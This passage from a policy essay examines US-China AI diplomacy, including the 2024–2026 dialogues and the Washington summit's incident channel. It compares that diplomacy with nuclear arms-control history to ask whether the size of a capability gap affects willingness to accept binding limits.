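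Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, don't expect the Chinese position to be permanent. They connect it to strong opposition to American containment, but think it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A smaller gap could then help, largely apart from its effect on bargaining power, because Chinese developers would encounter the same dangers soon after US developers did, and their government would not have to rely on an American company's account of them.

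Beijing's proposals combine safety with access to technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' progress. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. These proposals allow for safety rules but conflict with rules that keep chip controls in place. A bargain in which China accepted limits in return for chips would fit them better, but American supporters of pacing such as Amodei reject that exchange.

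### Official talks

The US and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next steps came at the two summits of 2026, in Beijing in May and in Washington in September.

At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

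A channel for incidents can prevent misunderstandings, for example if one country's AI agents attack computers in the other, but it doesn't restrict what either country may build. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs. It contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control. On this evidence, China, which was behind, spoke more readily about the risk, but neither leader offered to slow down.

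Only the American side has openly tied the talks to relative capability, in Bessent's remarks in May. The dates don't support his explanation well, because the governments were willing to talk both when the gap was very large and when it was moderate. The lag on the ECI peaked at 14 months in the month of the Geneva dialogue. It was about six months when Bessent spoke, and nearly seven by the time Xi visited Washington, since no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September had scored higher than K3.

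Another, simpler reason talks have been possible at such different gaps is that countries give up little by exchanging views. The theory concerns binding limits, which could take away a country's chance of winning, and the two governments have not started negotiating those.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union did reach that stage with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

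In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which was still far behind, declined. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969, it had roughly caught up in land-based missiles. The two countries signed the first agreements from those talks in May 1972. One limited missile defences, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

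These three cases fit the idea that a country that is behind rejects limits that would keep it there, but accepts limits once it has caught up. Even in 1972, though, parity depended on the measure used, as it does with AI benchmarks. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the United States had about twice as many warheads. This ambiguity helped because each government could tell its public that it had not accepted second place.

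Historians give several other causes for the failure of 1946. Stalin distrusted the United States and was already building a bomb. Inspections would have opened up a closed society, and without the veto the Soviet Union would have been outvoted. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that stopped his programme. The Americans would not give up their bombs in return for only a promise.

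To explain the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements, historians point to the cost of missile defences, which Congress was reluctant to fund, and to the Soviet Union's economic problems. Moscow had fought border clashes with China in 1969 and did not want Washington to side with Beijing. Nixon wanted a foreign policy success while the Vietnam War continued. Each side could also use satellites to count missile silos and submarines under construction without sending inspectors.

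An earlier treaty suggests that verification may have mattered more than parity. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the ban, but each side could also detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the countries could not agree on inspections. The 1972 agreement also covered things that each side could check from a distance, whereas the 1946 plan needed inspectors.

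AI differs from missiles in ways that weaken the comparison. By 1972 each country could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so a few extra missiles brought little advantage. A small lead in AI might matter much more, especially if AI speeds up AI research. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show how capable a model is. The balance in AI also shifts faster. The talks that led to the 1972 agreements took two and a half years, about five times the present lag between Chinese and American models, so either country's position could change several times during talks that long.

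### What so few cases can show

The record is good evidence that the size of the gap does not determine whether the two governments will talk, since they have talked both when the lag was 14 months and when it was six. It also shows that people can use one estimate to argue for almost any policy. They have cited a short lead as a reason to speed up, to tighten controls and to seek a deal, often within the same few months.

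There is much less evidence about binding limits on AI, because neither government has formally offered them to the other. In September, Beijing rejected an essay by an American executive who wanted to keep export controls. It could react very differently to a government proposal that relaxed those controls. Public statements are also part of the bargaining. Bessent had reason to describe the United States as negotiating from strength, and Chinese officials had reason to describe any proposed limit as containment, whatever each government believed in private.

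The nuclear cases add evidence from actual decisions about limits, but they come from one rivalry in which parity, satellites and better relations arrived within a few years of each other. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of those three changes.

The chip rule of November 2026 may provide a better test of the argument that a larger lead makes restraint possible. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, proponents of the argument should expect US officials to become more willing to slow down. It would count against the argument if officials used the larger lead only as proof that the controls work and should stay. A serious AI accident or a change in trade relations could still affect the result more than the gap does.
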